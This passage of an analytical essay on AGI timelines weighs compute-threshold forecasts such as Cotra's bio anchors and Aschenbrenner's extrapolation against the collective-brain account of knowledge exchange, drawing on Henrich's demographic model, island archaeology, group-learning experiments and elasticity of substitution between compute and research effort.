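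Cotra's threshold is much less precise than Son's 200 million chips, because her lowest and highest anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart. It is also relative to the methods of 2020, so it falls as methods improve.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 kept a compute requirement like Cotra's but assumed that AI systems would take over part of AI research before they could do all of it. This speeds up progress in chips and methods, so effective compute grows faster as it nears the requirement. The change moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated from earlier models, with little reference to the brain. He counted the orders of magnitude of effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, likened the difference to that between a preschooler and a bright high-school student, and argued that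 another increase of similar size was likely by 2027. He found it plausible that this would produce AGI.

Aschenbrenner's argument is easier to follow than Cotra's, but it depends heavily on Altman's logarithmic relationship between compute and intelligence. It assumes that equal multiples of compute bring equal gains in intelligence, and that the stages from preschooler to researcher are evenly spaced. We have no independent measurement of either.

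#### How the forecasts have done so far

Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the expected rate compounds to a 600-fold increase and the actual rate to a 140,000-fold increase.

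Both forecasters were close on how much companies would spend and how fast compute would get cheaper, so these factors explain little of the gap. But they assumed that methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, when efficiency in fact tripled each year. Cotra's forecast, the most influential compute-based forecast of AGI, therefore went wrong mainly because it underestimated how much new ideas would improve efficiency. She had relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's results for image recognition, then slowed the rate further because she doubted that progress on narrow benchmarks would carry over to a broad task. She had also written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

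According to Alexander, putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model moves its date for AGI to 2030. He also thinks the choice of anchors mattered less than critics claimed, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out and keeping only those that assume a human-sized brain and a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same answer.

By 2025, the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods tripled in efficiency every year from 2020, such a run was equivalent to roughly 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. That exceeds the lifetime anchor, which Cotra herself thought unlikely to be right. The short-horizon anchor is about 4,000 times larger than that figure, and the medium-horizon anchor is about a million times larger. At 10.7-fold growth a year, developers would pass those two in about 2029 and 2031. These estimates assume that the efficiency gains apply equally at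 every scale, which the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

Patel's sceptic estimated the threshold differently, by asking how low the loss would have to fall before a model could write a scientific paper that readers couldn't tell from a human one. He calculated that this would take 10³⁵ FLOP, close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. That figure now looks too high. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI has generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that software can check, and the largest training runs are still many orders of magnitude smaller than the sceptic's estimate. Mathematics is an unusually favourable field because a model can practise on problems with checkable answers, so this isn't quite the test he had in mind. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about using a loss curve to predict when a model will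 gain an ability.

The main objection to the premise is that current methods may never reach general intelligence, and none of these estimates can settle whether they will. The brain shows that some process reaches general intelligence with finite compute, but not that training a network on text and practice tasks is such a process. If current methods level off below general intelligence, no amount of scaling them will produce AGI, so there is no threshold to estimate.

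### The resources can be bought in time

Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of effective compute into three factors. The amount of compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade, and better methods have added about threefold a year. Multiplied together, these give 11.25-fold, which they round down to ten. It's instructive to see what happens over ten years if some of the factors stop:

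| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, investment and methods | 11.25× | 30 billion× |
| Chips and methods | 4.5× | 3.4 million× |
| Chips and investment | 3.75× | 550,000× |
| Chips only | 1.5× | 58× |

On these figures, progress would slow more if methods stopped improving than if investment stopped growing. The factors aren't really independent, though, because researchers need compute to find better methods.

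Investment is the factor least able to keep growing this fast. If the cost of a frontier training run grew 2.5-fold a year from the *International AI Safety Report*'s estimate of $500 million, it would reach $300 billion in about seven years. That is roughly 1% of US GDP, which Cotra thought was about the most anyone would spend. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, unless AI itself made the economy much bigger.

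Physical limits might come first. In 2024, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI studied whether the compute of the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That would mean a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. For comparison, mobile phone adoption grew at most twofold a year and solar capacity 1.5-fold, even at their fastest. Sevilla and colleagues looked at four possible obstacles:

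- **Power.** The run would take a data-centre campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts, or several campuses working together. They expected this to be available.
- **Chips.** They projected enough capacity for a run with the equivalent of 100 million H100s, though with a lot of uncertainty.
- **Data.** They thought that text together with images, video and other material would probably be sufficient.
- **Delay.** Training consists of steps that have to follow one another, and each takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. They didn't expect this to prevent a run of that size by 2030.

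They concluded that the growth was technically possible, but whether anyone would pay for it is a separate question. At the H100's price of about $30,000, 100 million of them would cost $3 trillion. If compute per dollar keeps improving 1.5-fold a year, the same capacity would cost around $260 billion by 2030. That is still an enormous sum, but a company can use the chips for many training runs and to serve customers in between. Genewein and colleagues regard current investment in energy and gigawatt-scale sites as a sign that the growth could continue until the end of the decade.

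In *Three Observations*, Altman sees no reason for the exponential growth of investment to stop soon, even if each step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. He claims that the value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises linearly, which means that each step multiplies the value by more than the previous step did. If he is right, and each step multiplies the value by more than ten, continued investment is almost certain. But if a tenfold increase in spending brought only a fivefold increase in value, investors would eventually stop. Altman gives no data for his claim and no figure for the multiplier, although the argument depends on this claim far more than on the logarithmic relation between intelligence and resources that people usually quote from the essay.

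He does give data for a related claim, that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. The price per token fell about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. Lower prices lead to more use, which can bring in more revenue. They can also hurt whoever paid to develop the expensive model, because customers soon get the same quality from someone else for much less.

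How much this matters depends on how uncertain the threshold is. At tenfold growth a year, developers would cross the whole range from Cotra's lifetime anchor to her evolution anchor in 13 years, so it would hardly matter which one was right. Crossing it would take about 20 years if only chips and methods improved, and about 74 if only chips did. The premise is plausible for the lower and middle anchors even if investment slows, but for the highest ones it depends on better methods or many more years of extraordinary spending.

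### No missing idea blocks the way

Supporters of this argument often cite Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who wrote in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build human knowledge into their programs. Each time, simpler methods based on search and learning outperformed those programs once enough compute was available.

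The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. He argued that once researchers have a design that keeps improving with size, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will develop because it is the easiest way to do well on the training task. The believer in Patel's debate argues that this might work because a model has to learn something about evolution to predict the next paragraph of a book about it, and something about people to predict a short story. He also points out that training on computer code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that they learn more than surface patterns.

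Genewein and colleagues find some theoretical support for the argument in AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI's measure of intelligence is the average reward an agent would collect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programs can approximate it, and the approximations improve with more compute. Training a very large network to predict varied data can be seen as one such approximation. They infer that the current approach might bring much more progress, though they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The measure of intelligence is continuous, so, like the Chinchilla formula, it contains no threshold. With crude methods, steady gains on it require compute to grow very rapidly.

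Sutton's lesson concerns general methods, but today's language models may not be the right method. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton himself doubted that they would lead to general intelligence, because they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force search fails in practically every realistic field, including chess. Programs got good at chess by searching more efficiently, using rules of thumb and estimates of which positions are worth exploring. More compute helped only because people had found a good way to use it.

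Three well-known researchers think current methods lack something needed for general AI, although they disagree about how much. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested that AGI may take one or two more breakthroughs. He also wants to push current methods as far as possible, since he expects them to be at least part of the final system. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, went further when he spoke to Patel in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, now with big computers. He doubted that making everything a hundred times larger would transform what the systems can do, and thought their main weakness was that they generalise much worse than people. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects language models altogether as a route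 to human-level intelligence. He thinks machines need to learn how the physical world works and plan with that knowledge, and that predicting text won't teach them to do so.

Genewein and colleagues, who include DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, report a relatively broad consensus that the current recipe of pre-training, post-training, and extra compute and tools during use is insufficient for human-level AGI. The missing ingredients they list include a much larger working memory, the ability to keep learning after training ends, and robust decision-making in interactive environments. If that consensus is right, the fourth premise is false as it stands.

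But a missing idea is much less of an obstacle if hundreds of well-funded people are looking for it than if nobody has thought of it. Genewein and colleagues distinguish between evolutions of the current approach, which many researchers are already working on with large models, and paradigm shifts, such as a completely new design or way of training. They put the ingredients on their list in the first group.

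Recent developments give some support to this more relaxed view. In December 2023, Patel's sceptic complained that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could raise a language model's underlying abilities. Less than a year later, OpenAI released a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Alexander counts the use of extra compute at this stage as one of only two kinks in the history of AI progress, the other being the faster growth of training runs from about 2010. This could be called a missing idea, since it wasn't just a bigger version of what came before and the strictest form of the scaling hypothesis therefore didn't predict it. But it didn't require abandoning large language models, and it gave developers another way to improve performance by adding compute.

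Patel put a 70% probability on scaling, better algorithms and better hardware together producing AGI by 2040, and 30% on language models and anything like them being a dead end. The 70% includes better algorithms, and hardly anyone who expects AGI soon believes that more chips would be enough without new ideas after 2026.

A weaker premise is therefore more plausible, namely that researchers will find whatever is missing by the time the chips are ready. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued similarly against Cotra's late dates. He thought that if deep learning wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, people would look hard for something better and probably find it sooner. As Alexander notes, no new paradigm had arrived by early 2026, but deep learning had progressed fast enough that Yudkowsky's shorter timeline still looked better than Cotra's. The weaker premise makes the argument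 easier to defend, but it no longer implies that resources are sufficient, because people must also find new ideas. A supporter then has to explain why money and compute would reliably produce those ideas.

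## The argument that intelligence grows through the exchange of knowledge

Anyone who thinks that AGI still requires new ideas needs a theory of where ideas come from. The knowledge-exchange account has one. People get most of what they know from other people, and new ideas come about when they combine and improve what they have picked up. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. Human capability consists mainly of knowledge that people have accumulated and shared.
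2. Knowledge accumulates faster when more people take part and when they learn better from one another.
3. Progress in AI continues this process.

If all three premises are true, the pace of AI progress depends on how many contribute knowledge and how well they share it. Anthropologists and psychologists have tested the first two on people, in research unrelated to AI. The third is newer and much harder to test. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, come closest to defending all three.

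### Societies as collective brains

Nobody alive could recreate the technology around them in a single lifetime. According to the collective brain hypothesis, a population's capacity to innovate depends on its size and on how well its members learn from one another. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare the members of a society to neurons and argue that an invention doesn't depend on any one genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on any one neuron.

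They describe three ways in which societies innovate. Some innovations are accidents. Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanised rubber when some rubber touched a hot stove, though he recognised its importance because he already knew about the industry's problems with rubber. Other innovations combine separate ideas. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and Robert Chambers and travelling among islands. Many more are small improvements on what already exists. For example, at least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan.

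Muthukrishna and Henrich picked these examples themselves, and they acknowledge that nobody has examined a random set of inventions in the same way. Simultaneous discovery also proves less than it seems to. If Darwin had died young, Wallace would still have published, so neither man was indispensable, but that doesn't mean anyone who had read Malthus could have thought of natural selection.

A critic could also point to the human brain, which is about 3.5 times as large as a chimpanzee's. Muthukrishna and Henrich answer that brains and culture grew together. Larger brains could store more know-how, and know-how such as cooking supplied the calories larger brains need. In their simulation, culture took off only under narrow conditions, and was more likely to if the ancestors were already good at learning by themselves. The first premise therefore can't mean that individual ability is unimportant.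 The premise is most convincing for roughly the last ten thousand years, when technology changed enormously and brains hardly did.

The premise also affects how we should read Cotra's lifetime anchor, which counts the computation one brain performs by age 32. The anchor leaves out the knowledge a person inherits from thousands of earlier generations, and someone who had spent those 32 years alone would know very little. Developers give language models much of this knowledge as training text, so the omission may not change the estimate much. Still, the brain isn't evidence that computation is enough without anything to learn from.

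### How many people it takes to keep a skill

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) states the second premise mathematically. In its model, N people make fishing nets, each with some level of skill. Every learner in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most end up worse than that expert, because they can watch what the expert does but have to guess why. A few end up better, through luck or experiment.

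Henrich describes the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the right. Its peak lies a distance α below the skill of the person copied, and α is large for skills that are hard to learn. Its spread, β, is large when learners interpret what they see very differently.

Copying the best person brings a gain, which we can work out exactly. Suppose that skill in the current generation also follows a Gumbel distribution, with its peak at a. The chance that one person's skill is below x is

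exp(−e^(−(x − a)/β))

The chance that all N people are below x is this expression raised to the power N, which moves the peak to the right by β ln N. The best person is therefore, on average, β ln N better than the average person.

The imperfect copying brings a loss. Because of the long tail, the average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577β above its peak, so learners fall short of the best person by α − 0.577β on average. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

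Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The skill improves if this is positive and decays if it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the critical number of learners:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 8, the exponent is about 7.42 and N* is about 1,670. A group with fewer learners than that will gradually lose the skill, however useful it is. Someone may occasionally reinvent the better technique, but the next generation won't copy it well enough to keep it.

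| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed | Change with 1,000 learners | Change with 4,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 230 | +1.5β | +2.9β |
| 7 | 620 | +0.5β | +1.9β |
| 8 | 1,670 | −0.5β | +0.9β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −1.5β | −0.1β |
| 10 | 12,400 | −2.5β | −1.1β |

So the knowledge-exchange account also has an input threshold, measured in participants instead of chips. Ability doesn't jump at the threshold, since the change per generation passes smoothly through zero. But the gap in ability between a group slightly above the threshold and a group slightly below it will keep growing.

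The formula also has the same kind of diminishing returns as Altman's curve. Each tenfold increase in learners adds 2.3β to the rate of improvement, whether the group grows from 100 to 1,000 or from 100 million to a billion. At least in large groups, how well people learn from one another matters more in this model than how many take part. If a new teaching method lowers α/β from 8 to 7, for example, the group can keep the skill with 620 learners instead of 1,670.

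N also counts only the people who can learn from the same expert, not the whole population. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, separated the two numbers by dividing the population into parts and giving each learner a realistically small network. Population size then had little effect on average skill under a wide range of conditions, and network size and the rate of copying errors usually mattered more. On this reasoning, a thousand laboratories would do little better than one if they never read each other's papers.

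### The evidence from islands

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, and their toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these, as well as hundreds of specialised tools. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanished, while stone tools improved slightly.

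Henrich estimates N at about 800, leaving out children, older people and the sex that didn't practise a given craft. At that size, the formula predicts that the islanders would lose skills with an α/β above about 7.3 and keep or improve the easier ones. This fits the pattern he describes only loosely, because nobody had measured α or β for any real tool. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would measure them.

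Henrich's comparison of the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego is a good answer to some archaeologists, who had suggested that Tasmanians gave up these tools because they no longer needed them in their climate. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder place on similar food, and they used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. There were at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

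But the history is disputed. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) cites a later review which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools after their isolation but then made more complex technologies, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. If that is right, the hardest skills weren't the ones that disappeared, and Henrich's best example is evidence against his argument.

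In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same effect in the fishing equipment of ten groups of Pacific islanders at the time of Western contact. They counted both the tools and their working parts. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. The number of tool types ranged from 13 in Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, which had 275,000 people. Islands with larger populations had more tools and more complicated ones, as did islands with more contact with others.

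Ten groups is a small sample, but a study of 40 small-scale farming and herding societies supports the same conclusion. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports that population size statistically accounts for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts, using logarithms of each quantity. The risk of running out of food, the main rival explanation, did not account for significantly more of the variation.

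Hunter-gatherers don't fit the pattern, as Krist Vaesen and colleagues emphasized in a 2016 critique. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that a census of one band misses the neighbours its members learn from. This may well be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since N then depends on contacts that nobody recorded. Vaesen and colleagues also attacked the model's assumption that everyone learns from the most skilled person. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, had already objected that the model rests on strong assumptions. Henrich had tried some alternatives in the original paper. A different bell curve gave qualitatively the same result. If people learn partly from their parents, everything slows down but the critical number stays the same.

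We also can't tell from the surveys whether the larger population or the better fishing equipment came first. People with better equipment catch more food, and more food supports a larger population. Muthukrishna and Henrich include this effect in their own theory. They also cite research in which larger cities had more patents per person, but inventive people may have moved to those cities because other inventive people were there.

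### Experiments on learning in groups

Psychologists can avoid this problem by setting group sizes themselves. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students, in groups of 2 to 16, make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. The players could see how well each design had scored and choose which one to study. Derex and colleagues concluded that larger groups made better tools, as Science News Explores reported in *Bigger groups make better tools*. But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse, so the result evidently depends on the method of analysis.

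In other experiments, larger groups did better. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found this effect with 80 people solving jigsaw puzzles. Muthukrishna and colleagues taught people to edit images and tie knots, and those who could learn from up to five others kept up their skills better than those who could learn from only one. In a version where the first generation were experts, skill fell faster, and to a lower level, when learners had fewer people to copy.

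Fay and colleagues got the opposite result with 543 students and paper planes. Each student in a chain studied one, two or four planes from the previous generation, depending on the condition, then built one and handed it on. Each chain ran for eight generations. Other students worked alone and built eight planes in a row.

| Condition | Change in flight distance over eight rounds |
|---|---|
| Working alone | +1.38 m |
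| Learning from one person | +1.21 m |
| Learning from two people | +0.22 m |
| Learning from four people | −0.23 m |

In theory, the larger groups had an advantage, because their planes varied more and their best plane in the first generation flew further. Students in every condition tended to copy the better planes, but the more planes they saw, the less closely they copied any of them, perhaps because people can't keep so much in mind at once. In Henrich's formula, going from one person to four should add β ln 4, or about 1.4β, to the improvement per generation. That benefit disappears if copying from four people at once raises α by more than the same amount.

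In the experiments by Derex and Muthukrishna, learners could ignore the bad examples by looking up the scores and studying only the best design, whereas Fay's students had to look at every plane. This difference is important because a larger group helps if its members have a way to find its best work. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, likewise credit political, legal and scientific institutions with turning mobs into wise crowds.

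Connecting everyone to everyone can also be a mistake. In 2016 Derex and Boyd compared groups of the same size that had to find increasingly complex solutions. In fully connected groups, people soon copied the same successful solution and stopped exploring others. Partially connected groups kept more variety, and some of them combined different discoveries into solutions that no fully connected group found. Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that there is an optimal amount of connection but think real societies are still well below it. That is plausible for the world as a whole, but less obviously true of a few hundred AI researchers who all read the same papers.

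The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. More participants help if they can find the best work, copy it accurately and still try different things, but the number of participants alone predicts much less.

### From human culture to AI

Evans and colleagues, all members of a Google research team, argue that every earlier leap in intelligence created a new social unit instead of a better individual brain. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people inherit knowledge without rediscovering it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could run a grain accounting system without understanding its effect on the economy.

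They see language models as the next step, because developers train them on the accumulated results of human communication. They expect progress to come from richer combinations of people and AI agents, in which agents split into copies, divide a task and merge the results. They picture intelligence "growing like a city" and reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone else. They also report that models trained to reason produce something like an internal debate.

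This is mainly an argument from analogy, and its crucial step is conditional. Evans and colleagues argue that AI will be social if it follows the path of earlier transitions. They don't measure how much exchange contributes to AI progress or compare its contribution with that of compute. The history is also more mixed than they suggest. If Muthukrishna and Henrich are right, human evolution involved bigger brains as much as bigger groups.

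If everything a language model knows comes from billions of people who wrote things down, then AI depends on past exchange. It may not depend on anyone continuing to contribute, because a laboratory can collect the text once and train on it as often as it likes. To conclude that future progress depends on continued exchange, we would also have to show that existing knowledge is insufficient.

Evans also wrote *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (Science, 2025) with Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and Cosma Shalizi. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others know, and they consider it a mistake to think of these models mainly as intelligent agents. This view supports the idea that the value of a model comes from shared knowledge. But it is an awkward basis for predictions about AGI, because someone who accepts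 it could expect AI to become steadily more useful as people contribute more, without ever expecting it to do nearly everything that a person can do.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) questions how people define AGI and distinguishes two assumptions that most definitions make. The first is that intelligence belongs to an individual person or system, not to a firm or a society. The second is that researchers should measure it by having a system do tasks alone. Not everyone makes the first assumption. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, compares machine intelligence with the intellectual capability of both one person and humanity combined.

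These assumptions affect what evidence people collect. Suppose a laboratory releases a model that is no better than its predecessor when working alone but much better at working with a team of doctors. A benchmark that tests the model by itself would show no progress. If many improvements are of this kind, standard tests understate the contribution of exchange. However, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't claim this. They argue that the choice of definition reflects people's values and influences which systems get built, and that could be true even if exchange contributed nothing to progress.

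### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a similar question in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a small project with a few deep insights might build an AI that could improve its own design and then overtake the rest of the world without needing much from it. Hanson expected most of an AI's power to come from content, meaning a vast number of separate facts, skills and methods. Since no project could produce more than a fraction of all useful content, he expected projects that traded with others to outgrow any that worked alone.

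They also disagreed about whether such trade was possible. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different designs could use each other's knowledge, because something one mind has learned may be meaningless inside another. Hanson expected common standards to develop, as they have in other industries, which would make sharing easy and put those that worked alone at a disadvantage.

Hanson was right that AI would need an enormous amount of content. He also looks right that AI systems could trade it, since models with quite different designs can all learn from text, including text that other models wrote. But he was too optimistic about Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Models trained with one general method absorbed far more content than any such team could type in, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. These results don't settle the main question of whether one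 project could get far ahead of everyone else. That depends on what happens when AI systems can do most AI research, which they can't do yet.

### Why machines might not need exchange

The simplest objection to the third premise is that AI doesn't have to develop as humans did. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, became better at Go than any person by playing against itself. It studied no human games, so it didn't need the knowledge that players had accumulated over thousands of years.

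Go is unusually well suited to self-play because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who has won. Nobody has yet trained a system to practise medicine or run a company this way. But models already train on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check, so a model might need human knowledge to get started and then go beyond it. If so, the account describes the early history of AI correctly but is a poor guide to its future.

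A deeper difference between people and machines is how they pass on knowledge. People exchange it partly because they have no better option. They learn slowly, mostly through talk and imitation, and what they haven't passed on is lost when they die. An engineer can copy a trained model exactly, and the copy immediately has all the original's knowledge. So perhaps Henrich's model is right about net-makers but irrelevant to AI.

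In his formula, exact copying loses nothing, so α is 0, but it also produces no variation, so β is 0 and skill never changes. A million identical copies that all do the same thing know no more than one. To improve, they have to try different things and then adopt whatever works best. If they do this with a positive spread β and still lose nothing in copying (α = 0), the critical number of learners is e^(−0.577), or about 0.56, so a single learner is enough to make progress. One copy improves by 0.577β per round, and a million copies improve by 14.4β.

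In this case, whoever owns the chips can decide how large N is. Laboratory A, which shares nothing with anyone, could run a collective brain of its own. More compute would mean more participants, so the knowledge-exchange account would lead to much the same predictions as Altman's.

One reply is that a million copies of a model aren't a million independent learners, because they have the same training and tend to have the same blind spots. Recombination works best when people bring together ideas that developed separately, and *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a later statement of the theory, names diversity as one of three levers of innovation, along with sociality and accurate transmission. But even if a million copies are worth only a hundred independent learners, the formula still gives an improvement of 5.2β per round, about 36% of the original figure, because improvement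 grows with the logarithm of the number of learners.

Another reply is that learners can't always tell whose work is best. A program can check a mathematical proof, but it may take years to find out whether a new way of running a hospital works, and the people who know whether it worked are in the hospital. The limit that Narayanan described to Cotra therefore applies to a million copies as much as to one.

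Evans and colleagues could also reply that a laboratory full of cooperating copies is itself a society, since they count agents that split and recombine as social intelligence. That would defend the third premise, but the account would no longer imply that people outside the laboratory matter. The disagreement with Altman would then be about the best way to organise a given amount of compute, a real but much smaller question.

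The case for exchange with outsiders is strongest where useful knowledge is scattered among many people and hard to check by computer, and weakest in mathematics, programming and perhaps AI research.

### Whether people ought to take part

Many people who write about participation in AI argue that people ought to have a say in a technology that will affect them. This normative claim is separate from the causal claim that AI progresses faster or further when more people contribute, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

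Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the normative claim that the people whom AI will affect should help decide which kinds of it are worth building. They argue that calling something intelligent partly describes it and partly expresses approval, so experts can't settle what counts as machine intelligence on technical grounds alone. They don't want a referendum on every question, and they mention elected representatives and citizens' assemblies as alternatives. They also borrow one causal idea from the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, who thought that democracies solve social problems better because they let people object. That idea is about social problems, so it is little help in predicting how quickly anyone will build AGI.

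*How AI Fails Us* (2021), by Divya Siddarth and colleagues, again including Evans, combines the two claims. It calls the pursuit of autonomous, human-like AI unproductive and dangerous. The first criticism is causal, since it holds that systems which help people cooperate would achieve more. The second is largely about the concentration of power in a small technical elite. The paper's positive examples include Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy. Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, develop a similar programme in *Plurality* (2024), a book about technology that helps people work together across their differences. These examples show that broad participation can produce useful things, but not that it would produce AGI sooner, which isn't what these writers want.

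The causal claim is about contributing to progress and the normative claim is about having a say in it, and in practice people can easily do one without the other. Someone whose old forum posts end up in a training set has contributed to a model without having any say in it, while a citizens' assembly that votes to delay a model has a say but slows progress. If Yudkowsky had been right that a small project could build AGI almost alone, the causal claim would be false, but the normative claim would arguably be more urgent because everyone else would have no bargaining power.

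If the causal claim is true, it still isn't necessarily a reason to encourage participation. People who think AI is already progressing too fast might want less exchange of technical knowledge, even if they also want the public to have more influence over what the laboratories do.

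## Whether better ideas can replace compute

A laboratory needs both chips and ideas, but the two accounts disagree about how far plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another.

If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher. The elasticity is 2 if it uses about 20% more, and 0.5 if it uses about 5% more.

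Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the standard formula to AI research:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for research, L is research effort (the thinking that goes into the work), and F is the research output they produce together. σ is the elasticity, and γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

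Take equal weights and one unit of each input, which gives one unit of output. Now keep compute fixed and multiply research effort by ten. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so output rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. With higher elasticities it rises further:

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the effort | Most that extra effort can ever give | Effort that makes up for having a tenth of the compute |
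|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit | 2.8 times |

The last column applies to the two hypothetical laboratories, since B has a tenth of A's compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, B can never match A's research output, however much it learns from others, which favours the resource-threshold account. At an elasticity of 2, B can match A's output with less than three times A's research effort, which favours the knowledge-exchange account. An elasticity of 1 doesn't clearly favour either account, because B can catch up but only with a lot of help.

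The formula is symmetrical when the weights are equal, so a low elasticity also weakens the case that chips are sufficient. Ten times the compute with the same research effort would multiply output by only 1.8. A high elasticity does not prove that exchange matters either, because a rich company could hire ten times as many researchers without sharing any of their knowledge.

### How fast methods have improved

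Researchers can't observe the quality of a method directly, so they estimate how much extra compute alone should have improved models and credit the rest of the improvement to algorithmic progress. Economists infer technological progress in much the same way, from growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, a halving of the necessary compute every eight months, means that a given level of performance takes about a third as much compute each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a newer method and got about a sixth. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. Then they assumed that

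capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family differ in size but share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute necessary for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

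This result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold saving each year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a twentyfold saving. The saving is larger when k is lower because extra compute then helps less, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no saving to a fiftyfold saving. The result also depends on which models are followed. When Ho, Denain and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold.

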